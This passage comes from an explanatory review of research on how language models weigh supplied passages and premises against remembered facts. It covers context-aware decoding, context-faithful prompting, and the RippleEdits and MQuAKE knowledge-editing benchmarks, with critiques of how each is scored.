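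Well-known facts were harder to displace once the model had given its own answer. Jeripity Venkata ranked subjects by views of their Wikipedia pages, and GPT-5.5 switched its answer on 94.6% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about the most popular. Page views are only a rough measure of how firmly a model has memorized a fact. The wording also changed between the first two columns, and telling a model that a source disagrees may by itself make it more cautious. The drop between those columns may therefore not be entirely due to the model having already given an answer, as Jeripity Venkata claims it is.

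Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, might handle conflicts better. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) gave six of them questions paired with passages and told them to evaluate each passage critically and decide whether to use it. The passage was false for questions about stable facts, such as where the baseball player Juan Soto was born, and true for questions about facts that had changed in 2025, such as his team.

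Qwen-3-8B gave the false passage's answer on 87% of the stable questions and the true passage's answer on 81% of the updated ones. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B followed both kinds of passage less often, at 58% for false passages and 64% for true updates. It relied less on the passages overall but was not much better at distinguishing true ones from false ones.

The chains of thought suggest why. When given false passages, Qwen-3-8B noted a conflict in only 17% of the chains analysed, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 42%. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B to consider whether the fact was likely to change, it answered correctly about updated facts 75% of the time, up from 64%, but it accepted false passages about stable facts as often as before. A model can also remark sensibly on a fact and then give an answer that doesn't follow from the remark.

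In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used harder questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that all five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. A language model then wrote a document supporting the most tempting wrong answer to each question. In a multiple-choice test, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. The Gemini model and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user.

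The rates differ a great deal between these studies, and so do the tasks. A model given one confident sentence about an obscure film has less reason to reject it than a model that has been told to be critical or has learned the subject well. But in all three studies, a single unsupported passage often led current or recent models to abandon remembered facts, so the preference for remembered answers that Longpre and colleagues found is not a general property of language models.

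### Claiming and supposing

If someone gives a model a document that places Paris in Italy and asks where Paris really is, the best answer is "France", perhaps with a note that the document is wrong. If they instead ask the model to suppose that Paris is in Italy, answering "France" doesn't do what they asked, and the correction doesn't help them because they already know the premise is false.

Researchers therefore score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Longpre and colleagues count a return to the original answer as an error, because they want the model to answer from the passage. Wallat and colleagues count it as a success when the passage is false. Luo and colleagues count it as a failure when a model mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer, which they call "flagged adoption", although such a reply would often be ideal if the model had been asked to suppose that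 the document was true.

The instructions in Jeripity Venkata's experiment come close to a test of this difference. All five models adopted the false answer every time when told to use only the document, but GPT-5.5 did so only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. No other change in his experiment had as large an effect. This suggests that the strongest of these models can give either answer, depending on the wording. But "use only the document" specifies where to look for the answer, whereas "suppose that" introduces a premise to reason from as if it were true. A direct test would keep the sentence about Paris and the question the same and change only the opening, from "According to this document" to "Suppose that".

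MemoTrap, a dataset of altered proverbs, tests whether a model follows a request to depart from memory, rather than whether it accepts a false claim. One item asks for a quotation that begins "Better late than" and ends in the word "early". The request does not present this as the real proverb, so a model that writes "never" has failed to follow an instruction, not rejected a falsehood. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, found that LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model without instruction training, got 25.8% of the items right, while FLAN-T5 XXL, a smaller model with such training, got 82.0%. These old results show that a model can fail to depart from memory even when it has no reason to doubt the request.

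### Changing the wording

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, found that a small change of wording could make a model follow a passage more closely. They put the passage in the mouth of a narrator and asked for his opinion. For the Paris example, the prompt would become:

Bob said, "Paris is in Italy." Which country is Paris in, in Bob's opinion?

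They tested this on GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) with altered passages from Natural Questions. As in the earlier work, a lower memorisation ratio means the model followed the passage more often.

| Prompt | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|
| Passage and question | 35.2% |
| Adding "based on the given text" | 16.6% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% |
| Bob's opinion, with an instruction to read the passage | 9.1% |
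| The same, with worked examples that use altered facts | 3.0% |

When the worked examples used unaltered facts, the ratio for the plain prompt rose from 35.2% to 53.3%, perhaps because a model could answer those examples from memory without reading the passages. On a second task, where the model had to identify how two people or organisations in a text were related, asking about Bob's opinion alone lowered the ratio only from 22.5% to 20.5%.

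Zhou and colleagues explain the effect by analogy with people. Someone can often answer a factual question from memory, but they have to listen to Bob to know what Bob thinks. The experiment doesn't show that the same thing happens in a network. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the attention heads that favour the prompt or memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

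Asking about Bob's opinion is also like asking the model to suppose something, since in both cases it can answer "Italy" without implying that Paris is really there. This may be part of why the method works, although the phrase "based on the given text" produces much of the same reduction.

### Changing how the model chooses words

Another method, which Shi and colleagues call context-aware decoding, changes the model's next-token probabilities instead of the prompt. It runs the model on the question with and without the passage, then further raises the probability of tokens that the passage made more likely.

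Let x be the question and any answer text so far, c the passage or premise, and y a possible next token. The adjusted probability is proportional to

p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

The fraction in brackets is above 1 if the passage made y more likely and below 1 if it made y less likely. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose that "France" and "Italy" are the only possible answers to the question about Paris. Without the premise the model gives "France" a probability of 98%, and with the premise 60%, so it would still answer "France". With α = 1, the scores are:

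France: 0.60 × (0.60 / 0.98) = 0.37  
Italy: 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.02) = 8.00

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives "Italy" a probability of 96%. The formula gives "Italy" a high score because the premise had raised its probability twentyfold, even though "France" was still more probable.

For LLaMA 30B, context-aware decoding with α = 1 raised accuracy from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap and from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions passages with substituted answers. The method needs no training, but it requires a second calculation for every token and access to the model's probabilities.

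A fixed α can do harm when there is little conflict to resolve. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, therefore recalculate α at each token from the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Let P be the probabilities without the passage and Q those with it. Then

α = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The whole expression is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common. In the Paris example it is about 0.19, which raises "Italy" from 40% to 56%, just enough to change the answer.

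The researchers measured the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on six question-answering datasets. NQ-Swap consists entirely of conflicts between the context and what the model remembers, while TriviaQA is an ordinary quiz dataset with supporting passages.

| Decoding | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 77.9% | 40.2% | 49.1% |
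| Adaptive | 62.3% | 82.5% | 62.5% |

The fixed version was best on NQ-Swap but cut the model's accuracy on TriviaQA by more than half. The adaptive version gained less on NQ-Swap but avoided most of the loss on TriviaQA. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a later method, CoCoA, that also accounts for how much the passage changes the model's uncertainty and whether the passage makes one answer stand out.

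### What instruction training does

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests and good replies. Goyal and colleagues found in 2024 that it can make a model attend less closely to the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises their explanation. Many training examples have answers that the model already knows. Training on these examples strengthens the remembered answers, since the model can produce the right reply without using any text in the prompt. This makes the model more likely to ignore a later prompt that contradicts one of those answers.

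*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) offers a related explanation, that a model could learn to give less weight to user-supplied text because few requests in three instruction datasets depended on it. Marking such requests during training improved performance on tasks that depend on user-supplied text.

*Dancing in Chains* (2024) describes an experiment in which training Vicuna-7B only on context-dependent tasks made it more faithful to supplied text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. This trade-off is not inevitable. Jeripity Venkata's five models all had instruction training, and they still adopted the answer from a single false sentence between 85% and 99% of the time.

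### Why more reliance on context is not propagation

In nearly all of these experiments the answer is in the passage, so a model can succeed by finding and repeating it. Zhou and colleagues say they did not test whether a model could use an updated fact in multi-step reasoning. The Eiffel Tower question also depends on the remembered link between the tower and Paris, and methods that weaken memory in general may suppress that link too.

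Jeripity Venkata's "only the document" condition included the instruction "Do not use any prior knowledge". This causes no problem if the question is where Paris is. But if the question is about the tower, a model that followed the instruction literally would have to reply that the document doesn't contain the answer.

Zhou and colleagues' prompts may have a similar effect. On questions that the supplied documents didn't answer, combining Bob's opinion with an instruction raised GPT-3.5's rate of correctly choosing "I don't know" from 30.6% to 87.8%. But a model told only that Paris is in Italy might also decline to answer a question about the Eiffel Tower, because the prompt doesn't mention the tower, even though the model could work out the answer.

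Context-aware decoding can only amplify an effect that the premise already has. If the model fails to connect the tower with Paris, the premise may leave its probabilities for the tower's country unchanged. In that case, the fraction in the formula is 1 for every answer, and changing α has no effect.

It can also amplify an effect that the premise shouldn't have. Suppose the question is about Marseille, and the mere presence of the word "Italy" in the prompt raises the probability of that answer from 1% to 10%. Ordinary decoding would still choose "France". With α = 1, the score for "France" is 0.90 × (0.90 / 0.99) = 0.82 and the score for "Italy" is 0.10 × (0.10 / 0.01) = 1.00, so the model moves Marseille to Italy too. The adaptive version would avoid this because it would set α to about 0.03 and leave "Italy" at 11%. But it wouldn't help with a tower that the model had failed to connect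 with Paris.

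## Tests that follow one changed fact to its neighbours in a knowledge graph

A model may answer in line with the premise and say "Italy" when asked about Paris, yet still answer other geography questions as if nothing had changed. Testing this requires questions about other facts, along with the correct answers, and a knowledge graph can supply both. RippleEdits, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, starts from a changed triple and follows the arrows around it. Because the full ripple effect can be very large, the benchmark tests only facts within two hops of the changed triple's subject or object.

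### Six kinds of question

The paper's main example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Each of the paper's six criteria tests a different kind of neighbouring fact.

| Criterion | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
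| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

The first four criteria test whether the right facts change, and the last two test whether other facts stay the same.

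The two compositionality criteria differ in where the changed arrow falls on the path. If an edit changes (e, r, o) to (e, r, o\*), the paths are:

Compositionality I: e → o\* → z\*  
Compositionality II: e′ → e → o\*

The question about the Eiffel Tower has the second form, where e′ is the tower, e is Paris and o\* is Italy. An example of the first form is "What is the capital of the country that Paris is in?", for which the answer, z\*, is Rome.

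As with the tower question, a model can answer Compositionality II and subject aliasing questions by copying the new object from the prompt. Compositionality I questions usually require the model to recall something about that object. Relation specificity penalises indiscriminate copying, such as naming Carminowe as Prince's mother.

### From Wikidata to an answer key

Cohen and colleagues generated the questions in four steps:

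1. Choose a triple from Wikidata. The "recent" subset contains newly added or changed facts, the "random" subset samples subjects from obscure to well known, and the "popular" subset uses subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.
2. For the random and popular subsets, replace the object with one from another triple that has the same relation. France's capital might become London, for example.
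3. Use rules to work out which neighbouring facts should change and what their new values are.
4. Turn each triple into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

The benchmark covers 54 relations. For each one, the researchers listed the relations that depend on it. The list for "mother" includes siblings, aunts and uncles, and when the mother changes, a handwritten rule makes the new mother's children the subject's siblings. The questions on logical generalisation come from such rules. The questions on relation specificity use relations outside the list, which should keep their values.

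The benchmark has 5,000 edits according to the abstract, but its subsets add up to only 4,000 (2,000 recent, 1,000 random and 1,000 popular). Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average, depending on the subset.

### In-context results from 2023

To test in-context editing, the researchers put the new fact before the question in a sentence such as "Imagine that London would have been the capital of France". They compared this with methods that edit a model's weights, including ROME, which makes a small change to the part of the network that appears to store the fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, both averaged over the six criteria and for logical generalisation (LG) alone.

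| Model and method | Average: recent | Average: random | Average: popular | LG: recent | LG: random | LG: popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompt | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| LLaMA 7B, prompt | 82.8 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 59.6 | 71.1 | 57.2 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 60.8 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 16.7 | 54.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, prompt | 69.9 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 48.3 | 78.6 | 37.5 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 71.4 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 36.4 |

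Across the three subsets, the prompt beat ROME by about 29 points on LLaMA and 12 on GPT-NeoX, although ROME was slightly ahead on recent facts with GPT-NeoX. The GPT-3 version was text-davinci-003, so these are historical results.

The averages overstate propagation because they include two criteria, subject aliasing and preservation, on which all three models scored at least 99% when the fact was in the prompt. Without those criteria, GPT-3's average on popular facts falls from 77.7% to 66.6%.

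GPT-3 did much worse than the far smaller LLaMA on logical generalisation. In 100 responses from each model to such questions, the researchers found that GPT-3 abstained in 49% and LLaMA in 28%. Abstention was also LLaMA's most common failure in their broader sample of wrong answers, accounting for 71% of them when the new fact was given in the prompt. When the fact was edited into the model with ROME instead, abstentions fell to 45%, while answers giving the old fact rose from 11% to 20.5% and unrelated or otherwise wrong answers from 18% to 34.5%.

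Cohen and colleagues suggest that changes to popular subjects are harder to propagate because more facts depend on them. That fits the difference between the random and popular subsets. But GPT-3 scored almost as low on logical generalisation for recent facts, whose subjects are mostly obscure, so popularity probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### What the scoring leaves out

The researchers left out facts that a model hadn't known beforehand and scored an edit only if the model gave the new object when asked for it directly. For GPT-3, this left 822 of the 2,000 recent edits, with 55% of the questions. The scores therefore don't predict how often a model will answer a hypothetical question correctly, which also depends on whether it accepts the premise and knows the other facts.

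The filters also leave each model with a different set of questions, so this selection could explain part of the gap between GPT-3 and LLaMA. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in a test on 100 popular edits. Between 18 and 99 remained, depending on the model and method, and the paper warns against comparing the scores without accounting for this.

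An answer counted as correct if any accepted name for the target appeared in the first 20 tokens, so "France, not Italy" would pass when the correct answer was "Italy". A model that explains its reasoning first could fail because it doesn't reach the answer within 20 tokens. On preservation, a model needed to name only one of the original objects, so it could forget all but one of Prince's siblings and still pass.

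RippleEdits also misses some over-propagation. After an edit that moves Paris to Italy, a relation-specificity question might be about the river in Paris, but none would be about Marseille, because all of these questions are about the edited subject. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check distant facts, and say it is unclear how to determine automatically which of those facts an edit should affect.

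A single average can't show whether a model changed too little or too much. To avoid this problem, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) separates the facts that should change from those that should stay the same. Its experiments cover only weight editing, on GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters.

### An answer key with one reading

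Replacing objects at random can create strange worlds. In another of the paper's examples, Bill Gates's wife becomes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who lived centuries ago. The replacement is a person, as the relation requires, but it's unclear whether she would be alive today or whether Gates would have lived in her century.

The rules avoid such questions by leaving every fact about the new object as it is in Wikidata. If London is France's capital, Compositionality I gives the capital of France all of London's properties, including its location in the United Kingdom. This treats the premise as meaning that France is governed from a foreign city. The premise could also mean that London is a French city, but a model that read it this way would lose points for answering that the capital is in France.

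The paper's examples conflict on one such rule. To illustrate relation specificity, Cohen and colleagues say that a new sibling shouldn't change Prince's mother. But their example of a logical generalisation rule is that a person has the same mother as their sibling. Applied to Prince, this rule would give him Carminowe's mother. The sentence in the prompt would also fit Carminowe having Prince's mother, or the two being half-brothers with different mothers.

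The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found all of them "sound", meaning that the subject and object were of the right type for the relation. A person's sibling was not a city, for example. They did not check whether the expected answer was the only reasonable consequence of the edit, so some of GPT-3's abstentions may have been sensible replies to questions with no clear answer. The recent subset is less vulnerable to this problem because its edits are meant to be true, so the answer key can rely on real-world facts. Wikidata may be incomplete or out of date, however.

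### MQuAKE and longer chains

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark focused on multi-hop questions. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The benchmark has a counterfactual part and a part based on real changes over time. Most later work uses 3,000 of the counterfactual cases, split equally among two-, three- and four-hop questions.

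The original paper, *MQuAKE*, concentrated on weight editing. Edited models could often answer paraphrases of the new fact but not questions about its consequences. In its tests, GPT-J answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly before editing but only 7.6% after ROME changed the relevant facts.

The same paper introduced MeLLo, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores the new facts as sentences outside the model. Given the question about the Eiffel Tower, it would work roughly as follows:

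1. The model writes a first sub-question, "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?", and answers "Paris" from memory.
2. A search program finds the most similar stored fact, and the model checks whether it contradicts the answer. It does not, so the answer stands.
3. The model writes a second sub-question, "Which country is Paris in?", and answers "France".
4. The program finds the stored fact that Paris is in Italy. This contradicts the answer, so the model changes it to "Italy".

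This procedure breaks up the question and checks for a contradiction at every step, which is much of what a model would have to do by itself after reading a premise in a prompt. It also depends on finding the right fact. MeLLo's accuracy with GPT-3 fell from 68.7% with the edits for one case to 41.2% with the edits for 3,000 cases. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call such fixed sequences of steps brittle because even a minor retrieval error can cause trouble.

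MQuAKE's scoring is also lenient. Each case has three versions of its question, written by GPT-3.5, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. A model with an independent 50% chance on each version would pass 87.5% of cases. Its answers to the three versions are probably related, so the real effect would be smaller. A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong intermediate step. For example, if a premise makes someone American, a model that treats them as Canadian will still correctly give "North America" as their country's continent. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore proposed a stricter measure that also requires every intermediate answer to be right.

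Many of the questions don't require a model to use its memory. In 1,065 of the 3,000 cases, every hop is edited, so a prompt that states all the edits contains the whole chain, and the model only has to join facts it can read. Only 513 cases have two hops and a single edit, like the Eiffel Tower question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates questions by whether the edited fact comes first or second and tests each hop individually. This can show which step failed, but the experiments again edit the weights of GPT-J.

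### Errors in the MQuAKE data

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited MQuAKE's data two years after MQuAKE appeared and found five kinds of error in the 3,000-case subset.

| Error | Example | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| An edit changes the right answer to an unedited case | One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another expects his country to be in Asia | 2,013 with 100 cases edited |
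| An edit changes the right answer to another edited case | Two cases give incompatible answers about the language of Helsinki | 998 with all cases edited |
| Edits contradict each other directly | Nintendo and Fiat each become the maker of the Ford Mustang | 3 |
| All versions of a question omit a step | A question about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer asks about Mohler's religion | 672 |
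| Cases are duplicated | | 4 |

The Helsinki error came from two edits that make sense separately. In one case, Helsinki's official language becomes Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien. In the other, Shakespeare becomes the creator of Finnish, and the question is who created the official language of the city where a games company has its headquarters. The company is in Helsinki, so the answer key gives "Shakespeare". But if both edits apply, the right answer is "Tolkien". Because of errors like this, a model can lose points for propagating a fact correctly.

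The paper reports that up to 33% or 76% of the questions and answers are corrupted. The 33% refers to the 998 cases in which edited cases interfere with each other. *DeepEdit* (2024) had already counted these and introduced a smaller benchmark without them. The 76% comes from the part based on real changes, when 100 cases are edited and the unedited ones are scored too. Zhong and colleagues note that this kind of error did not affect the original tests, which scored only edited cases.

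The audit's findings are less damaging for tests of a single stipulated fact, because edits from different cases can't interfere if the prompt states only the edits for the case being tested. The omitted steps still affect 22% of the subset, however many facts the prompt contains.

Zhong and colleagues corrected the conflicting edits, replaced the duplicates and had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite the questions. They also wrote a program that hides interfering edits when a case is tested. These corrections changed the scores of strong methods most. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, MeLLo's accuracy barely changed, from 14.4% to 14.6%. The researchers' own method, GWalk, stores the edits as a graph and looks up one relation at a time. Its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 57.4%.

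Correcting the data can't fix every problem with an answer key taken from a knowledge graph. The unedited answer for the creator of Finnish is Mikael Agricola, but he is usually credited with creating only its written form. Zhong and colleagues also point out that some facts don't fit naturally into triples, such as which actor in a Marvel film has a first name and surname with the same initial.

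### Adding worked reasoning to the prompt

A prompt that contains only "Imagine that" and a new fact doesn't help the model find the chain that connects the fact to the question. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added five worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and an answer. In one, the new fact is that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, which is really by Stephen King, and the question is about the author's nationality. The reasoning is that Dawkins wrote the book and is a citizen of the United Kingdom, so the answer is "British".

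The table compares this method, RippleCOT, with the plain prompt and with one that adds "Think step by step" after the question. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Model | "Imagine that" | "Think step by step" | RippleCOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, counterfactual | GPT-J | 67.2 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| MQuAKE, counterfactual | Vicuna-7B | 20.6 | 20.0 | 87.3 |
| MQuAKE, real changes | GPT-J | 71.8 | 66.9 | 83.2 |
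| MQuAKE, real changes | Vicuna-7B | 30.7 | 39.7 | 78.9 |
| RippleEdits | GPT-J | 26.1 | 30.2 | 47.5 |
| RippleEdits | Vicuna-7B | 82.0 | 43.2 | 89.8 |

RippleCOT beat the plain prompt in every row, by between 7.8 and 66.7 points. The paper reports gains of up to 87.1%, but that figure matches RippleCOT's lead on Vicuna-7B over fine-tuning, a form of retraining that scored only 0.2%. On RippleEdits with GPT-J, RippleCOT scored slightly below two weight-editing methods, ROME (48.4%) and MEMIT (50.2%).

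Asking for reasoning without giving examples lowered accuracy in four of the six rows, so these small models evidently needed to see how to break up a question. But the examples may also have helped simply by going through exactly the same steps as the test question. By default, the method picks the most similar examples from MQuAKE itself, which uses only 37 relations.

Zhao and colleagues also tried examples written by other models. When GPT-4o wrote them without seeing any from MQuAKE, GPT-J scored 72.7%, only 5.5 points above the plain prompt. When GPT-4 wrote them in the same way, GPT-J scored 80.8%, close to its 81.7% with MQuAKE's own examples. So the method can work without examples from the test data, but the gain depends on how good the examples are.

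Larger models from 2024 needed less help from the prompt. Replacing "Think step by step" with RippleCOT raised GPT-4o's score from 79.1% to 87.9%, GPT-4's from 79.1% to 88.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 75.8% to 85.2%. The paper doesn't name the dataset used in this comparison, but GPT-3's score matches its result on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions.

If these scores cover the same 3,000 cases that Zhong and colleagues audited, GPT-4 must have given the expected answer to about half of the questions with an omitted step. The prompt may have made this possible, because a model that has just read a premise about Albert Mohler's employer could guess that a question about his religion is meant to be about the employer's. It would then be marked correct for guessing what the tester meant, even though the literal question has a different answer.

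### More recent scores

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (August 2026) uses RippleEdits to compare several editing methods on the same subjects. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt worked best, scoring 39.6% with GPT-J and 43.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The three weight-editing methods tested on Qwen2.5-7B scored between 14.2% and 16.8%.

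These scores are far below the averages of about 80% that Cohen and colleagues reported for LLaMA 7B, but the two studies chose and scored their questions differently, so the gap doesn't show that models have become worse. Both found that putting the fact in the prompt gave a large advantage. None of these results comes from a leading 2026 model, so they don't show how well one would do on either benchmark.

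## Combining a premise with remembered facts it does not mention

A model can answer many MQuAKE questions from the stated edits alone, but the Eiffel Tower question requires it to combine the premise with a remembered fact. Yamin and colleagues tested this kind of combination directly, first in large commercial models and then in a small network they trained from scratch.

### Four kinds of premise

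The experiments on large models used causes and effects instead of places. Each prompt contained an instruction to assume that one event causes another, followed by a yes-or-no question about causation, so guessing would score about 50%. The premise could reinforce, add to or contradict the model's stored knowledge, or be irrelevant to the question.

The paper has two versions with different results. The first, *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or after fine-tuning on 160 counterfactual examples with worked explanations. The table shows its approximate accuracy. A dash marks a result that the paper gives only in a chart.

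| Premise | Question | Direct | Step by step | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing: heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 85% | Over 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Adding: heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | – | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicting: heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain promote cactus growth? | – | 50% | 75% |
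| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain lead to flooding? | 65% | 75% | 90% |

The later version also tests GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025. It reports accuracy of 90 to 100% on reinforcing premises and 60 to 75% on adding premises; the second figure rose to about 90% after fine-tuning. Accuracy on contradicting premises was again near 50%, even though the model is much stronger.

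Yamin and colleagues regard an added fact as a mild contradiction. A model has probably never read about Timmy, but it may weakly expect that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables.

### What the prompts leave open

A score near chance is surprising for GPT-4o. When Zhao and colleagues told the same model to think step by step, it answered 79.1% of their questions about changed facts correctly. The prompts in the appendix to Yamin and colleagues' paper suggest one reason for the gap. Filled in for the cactus example, the direct prompt would begin:

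Assume that heavy rain causes desert expansion. Given this statement, does heavy rain logically cause cactus growth?

The paper describes a contradicting premise as one that replaces an arrow in the model's knowledge graph. This description fits "Paris is in Italy", because a city is in only one country, but it does not fit the assumption that rain expands deserts, because an event can have many effects. The assumption gives rain a new effect and removes none of the old ones, so heavy rain would still waterlog the soil and rot the roots of cacti. Rain would then affect cacti in two opposite ways, and nothing in the prompt indicates which is stronger. The expected answer is presumably "yes", but "no" is defensible if the question is about the overall effect.

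Other premises have the same problem. The researchers had a language model generate the events, and for contradicting premises they asked it for effects opposite to what they should be. One example they gave it was that obesity leads to weight loss. Suppose the question were then whether obesity improves heart health. Weight loss would help the heart, but obesity could still strain it in the meantime.

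The word "logically" could also cause errors. After the premise about fatty food, a model might treat the question as asking whether flooding follows from that premise. It would then answer "no" even though it can recall that heavy rain causes floods. This could explain why GPT-4o, answering directly, got only about 65% of the irrelevant cases right, although they required nothing but recall.

The direct prompt also invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", and the step-by-step prompt did not, so the reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference in accuracy.

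These ambiguities probably don't explain every error. GPT-4o did well on reinforcing premises with the same templates, and it isn't clear from the templates alone how many of the contradicting questions have two defensible answers. The gains from fine-tuning fit either explanation, since a model could learn from 160 examples to combine facts better, or just that the answer key follows the path from the premise and ignores every other effect.

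### Whether the errors come from memory

The results don't support the word "exclusively" in the first version's abstract, which describes language models as "often resorting to exclusively using their parametric knowledge". If GPT-4o had relied only on memory, it would have done very well on irrelevant premises and scored near 0% on contradicting premises wherever the remembered answer is the opposite of the expected one. It did neither. The body of the paper says that GPT-4o's answers to contradicting premises oscillated between stored and contextual facts, which fits the scores better.

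The paper doesn't break down the errors by source, which would be hard to do with yes-or-no questions because a wrong "no" looks the same whether the model ignored the premise, read the question too literally or guessed. To tell context-ignoring from context-overfitting, a test needs questions on which the two failures produce different answers, like those about the Eiffel Tower.

The paper also claims that fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows and lower its performance on factual benchmarks, but it reports no scores on any. The closest evidence is accuracy when the premise is irrelevant and the model needs only its memory. Fine-tuning raised this accuracy from about 75% to 90% for GPT-4o. It lowered it for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which could mean that Llama had lost knowledge or that it had learned to apply every premise, relevant or not.

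### A small network with a known graph

Yamin and colleagues found clearer signs of the second problem in a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models. They trained it on an artificial graph of entities and relations until it could combine two facts with over 99% accuracy. Unlike with GPT-4o, they knew exactly which facts it had learned and that it could combine them.

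They then fine-tuned it on two-hop questions that each came with a premise. The premise could change the first hop, the second hop or neither, and the three kinds were equally common. If the question were which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the kinds would look like this:

| Premise | Hop changed | Right answer | Answer if the network ignores the premise | Answer if it repeats the premise's last entity |
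|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | First | Italy | France | Rome |
| Paris is in Italy | Second | Italy | France | Italy |
| New York is in Canada | Neither | France | France | Canada |

Each shortcut gives the right answer in only one row. The network first learned to repeat the entity in the premise, which gave it high accuracy on questions where the premise changed the second hop, but that accuracy fell as training continued. It never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although a third of its training examples had irrelevant premises. The researchers found the same weakness at several learning rates, which set the size of the adjustments made in training.

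This is context-overfitting, the opposite of what the paper reports for large models. Yamin and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial models heavily for factual accuracy, which could bias those models towards memory. They did not test this explanation.

To check whether the new question format had made the network forget its facts, they fine-tuned another copy only on questions with irrelevant premises. This copy answered almost all of them correctly, so the format had not made it forget. But a network can answer those questions correctly by ignoring every premise, so the result doesn't show that it learned to tell relevant premises from irrelevant ones.

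The network did learn that distinction when the researchers mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, using 20% of the arrows in the graph. Accuracy then approached 100% on all three kinds of question. Marking the counterfactual examples with a special symbol made learning faster. So the network's design doesn't prevent it from using memory selectively, and the timing of the training examples matters a lot.

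This weakens the paper's broader conclusion that current language models have no robust mechanism for using memory selectively. Large models are exposed to hypotheticals throughout their original training, although probably few that change one fact and work out its consequences. Adding the examples made the network learn ordinary facts more slowly. The paper calls this a trade-off, but slower learning doesn't necessarily mean the network ends up learning fewer facts.

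### When the model lacks the other facts

Before a model can combine a premise with a remembered fact, it has to know that fact. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *IfQA*, collected over 3,800 hypothetical questions from 188 paid online workers, who based them on Wikipedia passages. One question asks which mountain would be the highest if Mount Everest dropped by 300 metres. The answer takes four steps:

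1. Recall that Everest is 8,848 metres high.
2. Subtract 300 to get 8,548 metres.
3. Recall that the next-highest mountain, K2, is 8,611 metres high.
4. Compare the two and answer "K2".

Nothing in the question mentions K2. The premise makes it relevant, but the model has to find it.

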